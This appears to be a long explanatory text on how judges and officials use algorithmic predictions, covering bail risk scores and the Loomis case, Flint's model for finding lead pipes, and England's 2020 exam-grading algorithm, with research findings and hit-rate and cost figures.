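Judges may also have aims that the score leaves out. A judge who releases a risky defendant with small children may understand the risk and think it worth taking, so it would be unfair to count the release as a mistake. Bail is a better setting than sentencing for comparing judges with scores, because the law rules out most other aims in bail decisions.

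### A simulation in New York City

Jon Kleinberg and co-authors published the best-known comparison of judges and risk scores, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, in 2018. They trained a machine-learning model on New York City bail cases, mainly to predict missed court dates. They used differences in leniency between judges to estimate what many jailed defendants would have done if released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions.

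*Man and machine* reports that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more defendants at every level of risk rather than concentrating on the riskiest. In the simulation, following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The model could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities.

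The judges tended to err by releasing high-risk people whose current charge was minor and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A second model, trained only to predict the judges' decisions, also did better at reducing crime than the judges did. It presumably learned their usual habits without their day-to-day inconsistencies, which suggests that some of their errors were noise.

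Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases in which judges made such mistakes gave a clear improvement. Whether replacing all of their decisions was an improvement depended on how much weight one puts on jailing people unnecessarily.

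These gains come from simulations that assume the court follows the model's recommendations, but real judges can overrule the model.

### What happens when judges overrule the score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where judges already received recommendations from an algorithm. It covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges released 54% of the defendants the algorithm recommended jailing, and decided against releasing 12% of those it recommended releasing.

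An override might reflect better judgement about a defendant or just a more lenient judge. To separate the two, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. Misconduct among released defendants would be the same as under the algorithm if the judge was more lenient but ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm did, and lower if the judge was better at spotting risk.

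On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random. These estimates depend heavily on the random assignment of cases to judges. Without it, the estimated share of judges who did worse would range from 0% to 98%.

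Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about as often and for defendants with similar observable characteristics. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked, such as the defendant's address or a court officer's note about a threat to a witness. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict more. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges put more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges put more on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The groups had similar politics and years of experience, but the stronger judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

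The researchers tested whether the weaker judges were pursuing a different aim, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed court dates. The results were similar whether they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new violent crimes, or used a measure weighted by social cost. They were also similar within groups of defendants of the same race, age or seriousness of charge. An aim that none of these checks detected could still explain some overrides.

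The court cannot reliably identify the best judges, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise even with about 600 cases each. This makes it hard to let only the best judges overrule the algorithm and require the rest to follow it, as these findings seem to suggest. Teaching every judge to use the information that the best ones use may be more practical, and would be a system-level correction to the human part of the system.

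*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that more public pressure on judges barely changed misconduct by defendants. Shortly before a vote on their re-election, judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants, but they returned to their usual practice soon afterwards.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA before deciding whether to use it everywhere. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, officials called commissioners received the score and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of first hearings and decided the rest without them. They could release people on a signature bond, which requires no money, or demand cash bail.

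A trial like this avoids much of the missing-outcomes problem. Suppose that in each group of 1,000 defendants, 700 would behave well if released on a signature bond. Nobody knows that number, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. If commissioners release 600 of these people on a signature bond without the score and 580 with it, the score has caused about 20 more unnecessary demands for bail, and researchers can estimate that increase without knowing the total of 700.

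*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The score moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations, most visibly for people with high scores, but new crime hardly differed between cases with and without the score.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, defendants scoring 5 for new crime | 58% | 45% |
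| Bail of $500 or less, same defendants | 19% | 30% |
| Bail above $500, same defendants | 23% | 25% |
| New criminal activity, all defendants | 27% | 28% |

There were also no significant differences in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness, although the county had hoped for improvements.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses interim data on 1,891 cases to examine how the PSA would have performed by itself. Following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the human decisions did, especially for non-white defendants. The same was true of Llama 3, an open language model that the researchers gave the same facts and asked to act as the judge. Llama 3 is now old, so its result is weak evidence about current models.

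This result seems to contradict the finding that 90% of judges do worse than an algorithm, partly because the two studies made different comparisons. The study of the mid-Atlantic city held the release rate constant. The Dane County study used the PSA's own recommendations, which called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while commissioners working without the score required it in about 25%. Some of the PSA's extra errors therefore came from a stricter cutoff, which the county could have changed without changing how the score was calculated.

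How much this matters depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that human decisions were preferable if an unnecessary demand for bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. For new violent crime, which occurred in 5% of cases, human decisions were preferable even if an unnecessary demand for bail was about a third as bad as the crime. Below these ratios, the data did not favour either kind of decision.

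The algorithms also differed in quality. The mid-Atlantic city had built its tool from local cases and updated it several times. Dane County used a national tool, and Griffin and colleagues found that people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. The researchers think this is one likely reason the trial had no effect. Validating the tool on local cases might have revealed this weakness before any commissioner saw a score.

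Their other explanation is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but behave under cash bail or a similar condition. Of 1,000 arrested people, about 950 would therefore act the same way whatever the commissioner decided, and even perfect predictions could have prevented misconduct only among the other 50. If this is right, the county would gain little from improving either the score or the commissioners' decisions, and should look for something that works better than bail. Griffin and colleagues call both explanations their best guess.

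The county acted before these results were available. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that officials would receive the score for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the final report. Green would require the evidence before such a decision.

### How recommendations change what people do

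A recommendation can affect a decision without telling the judge anything new. Kentucky's judges already saw risk scores before June 2011, when the state added recommendations for cases below a certain score, as Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023) explains. The economist Alex Albright compared decisions on either side of that line and found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The risk predictions themselves had not changed, as McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?*

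Albright argues that judges risk less blame for a mistake when they have followed a recommendation. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the official tool advised release. This differs from automation bias because the judge may have read the file carefully and still prefer the choice that is safer for their own career. Training judges to be more sceptical would not remove that motive. A state that writes the recommendations can therefore change how many people go to jail without improving its predictions.

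US immigration officials use a risk tool that stopped recommending release on 5 June 2017. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that officers became only slightly more likely to override recommendations to detain, even though the tool now made many more of them. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. Although a person took part in each decision, officers and supervisors largely applied the new policy.

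Virginia gave judges risk scores for felony sentencing in the hope of sending fewer low-risk offenders to prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed some sentences in response, but it found no detectable improvement in public safety or drop in the number of people in prison. An earlier version of the paper also reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

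One reason was that judges had aims besides preventing reoffending. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they get high scores, but judges often treat youth as a reason for mercy. This leniency is an error if the only aim is to prevent reoffending, but not if the judge thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame. *Man and machine* reports that judges also departed from the recommendations in ways that gave Black defendants longer sentences, which this difference in aims does not justify. In a simulation, always following the tool would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, with slightly more reoffending.

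After Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted a risk score, it released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges, according to MDRC. But the county changed other bail policies at the same time, so the score may not have caused the improvement. A review of 22 observational studies found somewhat lower rates of imprisonment and reoffending where courts used risk tools, but the reviewers rated more than half of the studies at serious risk of bias.

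### Who bears the errors

The news organisation ProPublica studied how COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, rated defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS was wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants. But among defendants who were not arrested again, it had labelled Black defendants high risk far more often than white defendants, as the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) explains.

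This can happen even if a score means the same thing for everyone. In both groups of 1,000 people in the invented example below, police rearrest 60% of those a tool labels high risk and 20% of those it labels low risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 100 |
| Not rearrested | 600 | 760 |
| Not rearrested, but labelled high risk | 200 | 40 |
| Share of those not rearrested who were labelled high risk | 33% | 5% |

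A harmless person in group A is about six times as likely to get the high-risk label as a harmless person in the other group. The tool's makers can still truthfully say that the label is equally reliable in both groups. Except in unusual cases, no tool can satisfy both standards of fairness when the groups have different rearrest rates. A judge reviewing one file cannot resolve this conflict, because the imbalance appears only across many cases. Before the tool goes into use, somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

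The different rearrest rates may be misleading for the same reason as the past accusations used to train the fraud model in the earlier example. If officers patrol group A's neighbourhood more heavily, they will catch more of its offenders, and a tool trained on arrests will rate the group as riskier.

Missed court dates are a better measure because the court records attendance itself, and these records depend much less on where police patrol. The strongest comparisons partly avoid the problem by using this measure. Kleinberg's study relied mainly on missed court dates, and Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only these. However, people can miss court because they have no transport or cannot leave work. Offering them transport might prevent more absences than jailing them, and a score that predicts their absence does not show that they are dangerous.

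### Warnings to judges in *State v. Loomis*

The leading American case on risk scores also comes from Wisconsin, but it concerns sentencing rather than bail. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge mentioned this when refusing probation. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

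In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that his risk score violated due process because the company kept its method secret, because the score described groups rather than him, and because it took sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments but limited how judges may use such scores.

Judges may consider a score when they look for low-risk offenders to divert from prison, assess whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, or set the conditions of probation. The score cannot be the deciding factor in that assessment of safety, and judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison somebody or how severe the sentence should be. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate in practice, since diverting a person from prison is also a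 decision about imprisonment.

Every report containing a COMPAS score must carry a written warning about these limits. It should also tell the judge that:

- the company has kept secret how the tool weighs its factors;
- scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies suggest that the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring;
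- the corrections department, not sentencing judges, was the intended user.

A sentence partly punishes a past act, and a score designed to predict future crime cannot measure how much punishment somebody deserves. The court's rule addresses this one problem by keeping the score out of decisions about how severe a sentence should be.

The warnings are less useful against the errors that researchers later measured, because they are the same for every defendant and cannot help a judge tell an accurate score from a misleading one. A judge who reads that the tool may overrate the risk of minority offenders does not learn by how much, and adjusting a sentence because of a defendant's race would be unlawful. The warnings may only make judges more cautious about scores in general and so lead them to override more of them. If Wisconsin's sentencing judges resemble most of the bail judges whom Angelova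 and colleagues studied, those overrides would make the predictions less accurate.

The duty to give independent reasons is also easy to satisfy. Loomis's trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. That may be true, but nobody can check it. Researchers in Kentucky could detect the influence of recommendations only by comparing many cases, whereas an appeal court looks at a single case.

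The missing validation study mentioned in the warning might have helped. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin said that states using such tools must be able to maintain them and monitor their accuracy, but it did not require a local study before COMPAS could be used. It said courts could drop the warning about validation once a local study had been done, which gives the state a small incentive to do one. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The company that made the tool had asked to submit a brief explaining it, and the court had refused.

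### Reviewers outside the courts

Judges may be unusual reviewers. They are independent, have decided many similar cases, and often disagree with the score. Reviewers in other fields seem more inclined to accept a machine's output.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). People working with AI did better on average than people working alone, but the combination did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to make the results worse when the AI was better.

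This matches the bail research fairly well. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city were worse than the algorithm at predicting misconduct, and their overrides lowered accuracy. The few who were better at it improved on the algorithm's predictions. But an agency cannot tell from an average across 106 experiments whether its own staff would do better or worse than its software. Ruth's caseworker would be better than the software at noticing a double payday and might be worse at predicting fraud.

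The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would catch discrimination in advice from software. About 1,400 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany used the advice to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received advice from a fair system and others from one that discriminated, and both groups followed the advice equally often. A law that relies on human oversight to prevent discrimination works only if reviewers notice it, and these reviewers mostly did not act as if they had.

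Kyra Wilson and colleagues found something similar in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an experiment in which 528 people chose job applicants with or without advice from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with neutral AI, they chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI strongly favoured one race, its advice led them to favour that race too, in up to 90% of cases.

Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by bad advice from AI. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had already trained in the use of AI diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in the advice given to one group. That group scored about 73%, compared with 85% for doctors who received correct advice. The experiment measured how doctors respond to mistakes in the advice, which newer models make less often.

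These experiments are artificial, since nobody lost a job or a loan and the participants faced no appeal or lawsuit. They still show how an operator could test its own reviewers. Ruth's agency could mix 100 old refusals it knows were wrong into its caseworkers' files, without affecting any real applicant, and count how many the caseworkers reverse. If they catch 80, the review is worth paying for. If they catch five, the agency should find out whether they lack time, information or authority before it describes their approval as a safeguard.

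## Flint's lead pipes: a predictive model dropped and restored under a court settlement

From 2016, machine learning helped Flint, Michigan, find homes with lead pipes. A new contractor dropped the model in 2018, and a court settlement restored it in 2019. By 2025 crews had checked about 28,000 homes. The effect of dropping a model is easier to measure here than in decisions to jail defendants, because a crew that digs up a pipe can see what it is made of, whereas a court never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

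In April 2014 a state-appointed manager switched Flint's water supply to the Flint River, and nobody treated the water to prevent corrosion. The water stripped the protective coating from old pipes, and lead leached into the drinking water. The main suspected source was the service lines, which connect each home to the main under the street. The city needed to replace those made of lead or galvanized steel, but it did not know which homes had them.

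### How the model chose where to dig

Officials found over 100,000 handwritten index cards in the water department's basement, along with annotated maps. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) compared these records with inspected pipes. About a quarter of the 1,489 homes listed as having copper lines had lead or galvanized steel in at least part of the line. Digging cost about $2,500 for a home with copper and $5,000 for one that needed a new pipe.

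The researchers' model estimated the probability that each home had a hazardous pipe. It used the home's age, value and location, the old records, water tests, and state inspections of the pipes visible in basements. A large set of decision trees produced a first estimate. A second calculation adjusted that estimate for the neighbourhood, keeping it closer to the city average where crews had dug few holes.

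For the first digs, officials chose homes where they expected lead, and by late September 2016 crews had found it at 165 of 171 homes. A model trained only on those homes would have predicted too much lead elsewhere, so the researchers asked the city to check a wider sample with hydrovac trucks, which loosen the soil with a water jet and suck it out. Each inspection cost as little as $250.

The method then repeated three steps. Hydrovac crews inspected homes whose pipes were hard to predict, because digging at a home with a 99% risk adds little information. Replacement crews went to the homes with the highest estimated risk. Contractors entered what they found in an app, and the researchers recalculated the probabilities for the remaining homes.

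On 1,606 homes held back from training, the model was right 91.6% of the time. It caught about 97% of hazardous pipes but also flagged about 27% of safe ones. (One passage of the paper swaps these error rates, but only the rates given here fit the overall accuracy.) Its area under the curve was about 0.94, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for the pretrial tools described earlier. The test may overstate the model's performance, because the researchers split the homes at random and neighbouring homes often have the same kind of pipe.

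Officials did not always follow the model. Abernethy and colleagues write that it guided the hydrovac inspections but had less influence on which homes got new pipes, because those choices were politically and logistically harder. In their simulation, following it fully would have cut unnecessary replacement visits from 18.8% to 2%. The model and the small team that ran the programme under Michael McDaniel, a retired general, therefore both contributed to the high hit rates of 2017.

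### What changed in 2018

In December 2017 the city signed a $5 million contract with AECOM, a large engineering firm, to take over. McDaniel's contract had ended in October, so the two teams never overlapped. According to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), Eric Schwartz, one of the model's designers, emailed AECOM's project manager, Alan Wong, five times in early 2018 and got no answer. Wong said his company had received only a heat map of the city, while Schwartz said his team had offered a probability for every address. That summer, according to Bridge Michigan, Wong swore in court papers that he knew of no algorithm that could reliably predict what such old buried pipes were made of, although an appendix to his statement contained a map based on the researchers' predictions.

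Mayor Karen Weaver's administration wanted work in every council ward, so AECOM drew ten zones across the city. Weaver also had crews dig at every house on selected blocks instead of skipping those likely to have copper. In the middle of the year, she stopped the hydrovac inspections because crews had missed lead when the small holes exposed only part of a pipe.

From January to August, crews dug at 1,220 homes in the Second Ward and found hazardous pipes at 46. In the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted a hit rate of 80%, they dug at only 163 homes and found hazardous pipes at 156.

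The city's legal targets did little to discourage this. Concerned Pastors for Social Action, a resident named Melissa Mays, the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the city and state in 2016. The March 2017 settlement required at least 6,000 excavations by the start of 2018, 12,000 by the start of 2019 and 18,000 by the start of 2020. An excavation counted toward these minimums whether it found copper or lead. In December 2018, City of Flint's *Mayor Weaver’s FAST Start Program Ahead of Schedule with 18,313 Excavations Completed* (2018) announced that the city was a year ahead. NRDC's *City Misleads Flint Residents* objected that the settlement also required the city to target the homes most likely to have hazardous pipes, and that over 80% of that year's excavations had found copper. The state, which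 was paying for the work, threatened to withhold reimbursement.

### Comparing the hit rates

Published accounts put the hit rate at 70% or 80% before the change and at 15% or 21% after it. The 21% comes from an analysis filed in court in 2018. Water Online's *Flint Returns To Machine Learning Solution For Lead Line Replacement* (2019) cites that analysis through a local news report.

| Hit rate | Period | What it counts | Source |
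|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 2016 to September 2017 | Visits to replace a pipe | Abernethy and colleagues |
| 70% | To the end of 2017 | All homes checked: 6,228 of 8,833 | Route Fifty |
| 21% | Part of 2018 | Unclear | Water Online |
| 15% | 2018, to mid-December | All homes checked: 1,567 of 10,531 | Route Fifty |

The two earlier figures differ mainly because the 70% includes hydrovac inspections, many of which crews made to learn about homes whose pipe material was uncertain. City of Flint's *Mayor Weaver Responds to Motion Filed Against City in Federal Court*, from December 2017, counts 1,439 homes with copper pipes separately from the hydrovac checks. Comparing that count with the 6,228 replacements gives a hit rate of 81%. The 15% appears to cover every property explored in 2018, so 70% is the fairer figure to compare it with.

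An earlier cutoff date cannot explain the 21%, because *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) puts the rate below 20% in every month of 2018. The court analysis probably counted digs differently.

At the earlier rate of 6,228 pipes at 8,833 homes, crews would have needed only about 2,200 digs to find the 1,567 pipes, some 8,300 fewer than they made. This overstates the number of unnecessary digs, because McDaniel's team had started where lead was most common, which left homes where it was less common. Crews eventually replaced nearly 11,000 pipes at 28,000 homes, so roughly 4,800 of those pipes were at the 19,200 homes still unchecked at the end of 2017. At the earlier rate, the 10,531 digs would have found about 7,400 pipes, far more than remained.

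Even so, the same totals show that the city did worse in 2018 than it would have by choosing addresses at random, which was also the conclusion of the court analysis. About 25% of the unchecked homes had hazardous pipes, so random selection would have found about 2,600 such homes instead of 1,567.

Stopping hydrovac inspections made poor targeting much more expensive. Webb and colleagues assume that a replacement costs $5,000 and an unnecessary excavation $3,000. If *r* is the hit rate, each replaced pipe costs $5,000 + $3,000 × (1/*r* − 1). If every home were first checked by hydrovac and the inspections always worked, each would cost $5,000 + $250/*r*.

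| Cost per replaced pipe | Full excavation | Hydrovac first |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate of 70% | $6,286 | $5,357 |
| Hit rate of 15% | $22,000 | $6,667 |

Pavement stopped a fifth to a quarter of hydrovac attempts, and some of the others missed lead. Even so, much of the extra cost came from combining broad coverage with the most expensive way of checking. Water Online reports that reburying copper pipes cost $19.4 million. The city would have spent some of that money later anyway, because it eventually had to check nearly every home. But the delay for families with lead pipes could not be undone. These families were also more likely to live in cheaper homes, so spreading the work evenly across wards delayed help for many poorer residents.

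### People with a different aim

The drop in 2018 does not show that people are worse than software at finding lead, because Weaver and AECOM were trying to cover every ward and check every house on a block, and they changed the contractor and the digging method in the same year. When officials did set out to find lead in 2016, they chose homes largely by water tests and the residents' vulnerability, and found it at 96% of them. Those were easy cases in a few neighbourhoods, but they suggest that people choosing homes in order to find lead would have done much better than 15%.

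The year provides a good test of the model's predictions because crews dug in places they would not have chosen using the model. In the five precincts where they dug most, crews found about 130 hazardous pipes at 1,565 homes, while the model's earlier estimates implied about 300. In three of the precincts it ranked highest, crews dug at only 74 homes and found 73 hazardous pipes, while the model implied 63. The model was therefore good at ranking neighbourhoods but poorly calibrated, with estimates too high where lead was rare and too low where it was common. The ranking was enough to decide where to dig first, but a city deciding which homes to leave alone would also need accurate probabilities.

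The Flint case is a weaker guide to decisions about people. A pipe's material is a fixed fact that excavation can establish. Identifying it is more like reading Ruth's payslips than predicting whether a defendant will return to court, and it requires no judgement about blame or mercy. If the model wrongly predicts copper, the harm comes from the delay in replacing the lead pipe, and a later excavation can correct the error.

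### Why residents distrusted the ranking

Weaver said residents complained that crews had worked on a neighbour's house but skipped theirs. Wong thought people would not accept being told to trust a computer model. They had reason to be wary, since officials had already assured them that the water was safe. In NRDC's *Fighting the Tide of Watered Down Justice*, local outreach worker Brandon Smith traces much of the mistrust to those assurances.

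The model could also be wrong when it predicted copper. If it missed 3% of hazardous pipes, as it did in testing, a city that dug only where it predicted danger would have left about 330 of the nearly 11,000 hazardous pipes in the ground. A family would have no way of knowing whether its pipe was one of them, which is a reason to want every home checked. Huq's example of a good model lost to community pressure omits this reason.

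In February 2019, the parties agreed on new terms that gave the model a narrower role. According to NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*, the city had to work from a list of up to 5,200 addresses with the highest predicted risk. With limited exceptions, crews could not dig anywhere else until they had finished the list, and the city had to report its progress each month. Unlike the original excavation targets, these terms rewarded finding lead.

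Homes with a low ranking were still entitled to a check. The amended settlement covered all of the roughly 28,400 homes that had an active water account in March 2017 or later, and only excavation counted as proof. In 2020 the city declined to dig at nearly all of the 180 homes in two neighbourhoods, arguing that they were too new to have lead pipes. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020) required the city to dig. Judge David Lawson wrote that the likelihood of finding lead concerned "only the question of priority".

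The evidence supported him. The city's records for the two neighbourhoods were full of gaps, and crews had found hazardous pipes in three of eight earlier digs there. The model predicted hazardous pipes at 48 of the 180 homes. Elsewhere in Flint, crews had found lead at two of 100 homes listed in records as built in 2000 or later.

Residents did not have to suspect an error or file an appeal to get this check. The arrangement was affordable because a dig costs a few thousand dollars at most, the number of homes was limited and the state was paying. But residents still had to consent, so the city had to reach them.

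### Missed deadlines and completion

Webb and colleagues report that in 2019 hit rates nearly returned to their earlier level. The improvement could not last once crews had worked through the priority list. Between early December 2018 and October 2020, crews replaced about 2,000 pipes in about 7,800 digs, a hit rate of 26%.

The city had promised to finish by March 2020. The pandemic interrupted the work, and the parties agreed to new deadlines, which the city also missed. By April 2022 it still had to seek consent at 1,369 homes. It had wrongly told contractors to skip homes without active water accounts, though many of those homes qualified. It also lacked reliable records of which lawns, pavements and driveways it had repaired after digging.

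In March 2024 Lawson found the city in contempt (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Order Granting in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion for Contempt*). He concluded that the city had made real efforts only after the plaintiffs returned to court for the sixth time. None of the failures came from the model, which was used only to rank addresses, while the city had to visit homes and keep records.

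Lawson declined to fine the city $500 a day because of its finances, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flint Held in Contempt for Replacing Lead Pipes Too Slowly* (2024). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri* records that the city instead had to pay about $62,000 of the plaintiffs' legal costs. The plaintiffs' persistence and the monthly reports, which let them compare the city's claims with its own lists of addresses, mattered more than the money. The plaintiffs' analyst found 704 excavated properties missing from the city's repair reports, and a contractor later confirmed that 582 of them still needed an inspection.

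The state took over the remaining work in 2024. Crews finished the required replacements in June 2025, more than five years after the original deadline, according to NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*. A few lead pipes that the settlement did not cover remained in the ground.

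## England's 2020 exam grades: from an algorithm back to teachers

England abandoned a statistical model for grading pupils four days after the first results came out and never brought it back, whereas a court settlement restored Flint's model after a year. On 13 August 2020, pupils received their A-level grades, which decide most university places at 18 and run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. Software had calculated most of the grades because nobody had sat the exams. On 17 August, the government and the exams regulator, Ofqual, let every pupil have the grade their school had proposed if it was higher than the calculated one.

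### Why there were no exams

According to the *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education* (2025), neither the department nor Ofqual had a plan for cancelling a whole summer of exams. On 16 March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, officials gave the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, three options: hold the exams on time, delay them until September, or cancel them and moderate teachers' assessments. Officials feared that a delay would hurt poorer pupils most, after months of learning at home, and recommended planning to hold the exams on time. They also warned that moderation would probably lower the grades teachers gave and provoke many challenges.

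Two days later the government closed schools to most pupils and cancelled the exams, for which about a million young people would have travelled to exam halls. The department has found no record of exactly how ministers reached that decision. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later told MPs that the regulator had preferred socially distanced exams, according to the House of Commons' *Awarding of Qualifications* (2020).

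On 31 March Williamson directed Ofqual to arrange calculated grades and, as far as possible, to keep their distribution similar to that of previous years. Teachers' grades alone would probably not have kept it similar. Ofqual's technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), cites research in which teachers predicted about half of grades correctly, a third too high and a sixth too low. They were better at ranking pupils. Ofqual therefore asked schools to grade each pupil and rank the pupils in each subject.

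The grades that schools submitted in June would have raised the share of A-level entries with an A or A* from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%. Almost all teachers interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others. Oldroyd reports that some submitted no grades below an A, although they normally had a full spread.

### How the model set a grade

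In most classes the model used the teachers' ranking and ignored their grades. It first predicted how many pupils in the class would get each grade, then handed the grades out in rank order. For each grade, the predicted share of the class reaching it or better was

*c* + *r*(*q* − *p*).

Here *c* is the share of the school's pupils who reached that grade in the subject over the previous three years. *q* and *p* adjust for changes in ability, using GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16. *q* is the share of this year's pupils who would reach the grade if they did as well as pupils nationally with similar GCSE results, and *p* is the same figure for the school's past pupils. *r* reduces the adjustment when many pupils have no usable GCSE record.

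Suppose Amira studies physics in a class of 20 at a school where none of the last 60 physics pupils got above a B. Her teachers propose an A* and rank her first. Her GCSEs are in the top tenth nationally, and the rest of the class is like earlier classes, so in effect she has replaced a pupil with middling GCSEs. Every pupil has a GCSE record, so *r* is 1. The percentages below come from Ofqual's illustration of the method.

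| | A* | A or better |
|---|---|---|
| The school's past pupils | 0% | 0% |
| Pupils nationally with GCSEs like Amira's | 36.1% | 78.6% |
| Pupils nationally with middling GCSEs | 0.5% | 6.7% |
| Number predicted for the class | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Number awarded | 0 | 1 |

Amira gets an A. No pupil in her position could get an A*, however good their work, because one pupil's GCSEs cannot raise the prediction for the class enough. Her classmates' GCSEs can also lower her grade. If two of them have somewhat weaker GCSEs than their predecessors, in the fifth of Ofqual's ten bands instead of the third, the predicted number of pupils with an A or better falls to 0.39. That rounds to zero, so Amira gets a B. A final national adjustment could still change the grades of pupils close to a boundary, but not the pupils' order.

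The method could also give pupils failing grades. In Ofqual's worked example, 4 of a school's 89 past pupils had failed, and the pupil ranked last in a class of 35 received a U. The method did not use the grade that teachers had proposed for that pupil.

Exam boards also use statistical predictions in normal years, but they make them for the whole country. Ofqual (2025) told the UK's Covid-19 inquiry that maintaining standards is like keeping a hurdle at the same height, so that more people can clear it in a good year. The 2020 model instead fixed in advance how many pupils at each school would meet the standard.

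Small classes needed different treatment because the results of a few past pupils are weak evidence of how the next few will do. Ofqual measured size with the harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either this year's class or the past group is small. When this mean was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. From 5 to 15 the model blended those grades with its own prediction, and above 15 it used only the prediction. If a school had entered the same number of pupils each year, the harmonic mean was one and a half times the class size. A class of three got its teachers' grades, a class of six got a blend that gave those grades 60% of the weight, and a class of ten got a result that gave them none.

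This was statistically sound, but it meant that only pupils in small classes benefited from their teachers' optimism. Ofqual foresaw the problem and could have offset the generous grades by lowering grades in large classes, but it chose to let national results rise.

### How accurate the model was

Ofqual tested the model by using it to predict the 2019 grades. At schools with at least ten entries in a subject, more than 90% of its predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. This is a loose standard, since giving everybody in England a B in 2019 would have been within one grade for 68% of entries.

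Ofqual also compared how often the model produced exactly the right grade with how often an examiner's ordinary marking leads to the same grade as a senior examiner's. The two rates were broadly similar. But Ofqual had no teacher rankings for 2019, so it assumed that teachers would put pupils in the right order. The real grades would also contain ranking errors.

In August 2020 the model lowered 39.1% of the grades that schools had proposed (about 281,000) and raised 2.2%. It lowered about 25,000 by two grades or more. Overall results were still slightly higher than in 2019, but some kinds of school gained much more than others.

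| Share of entries with an A or A* | 2019 | 2020, from the model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) schools | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive schools | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academies | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state schools | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
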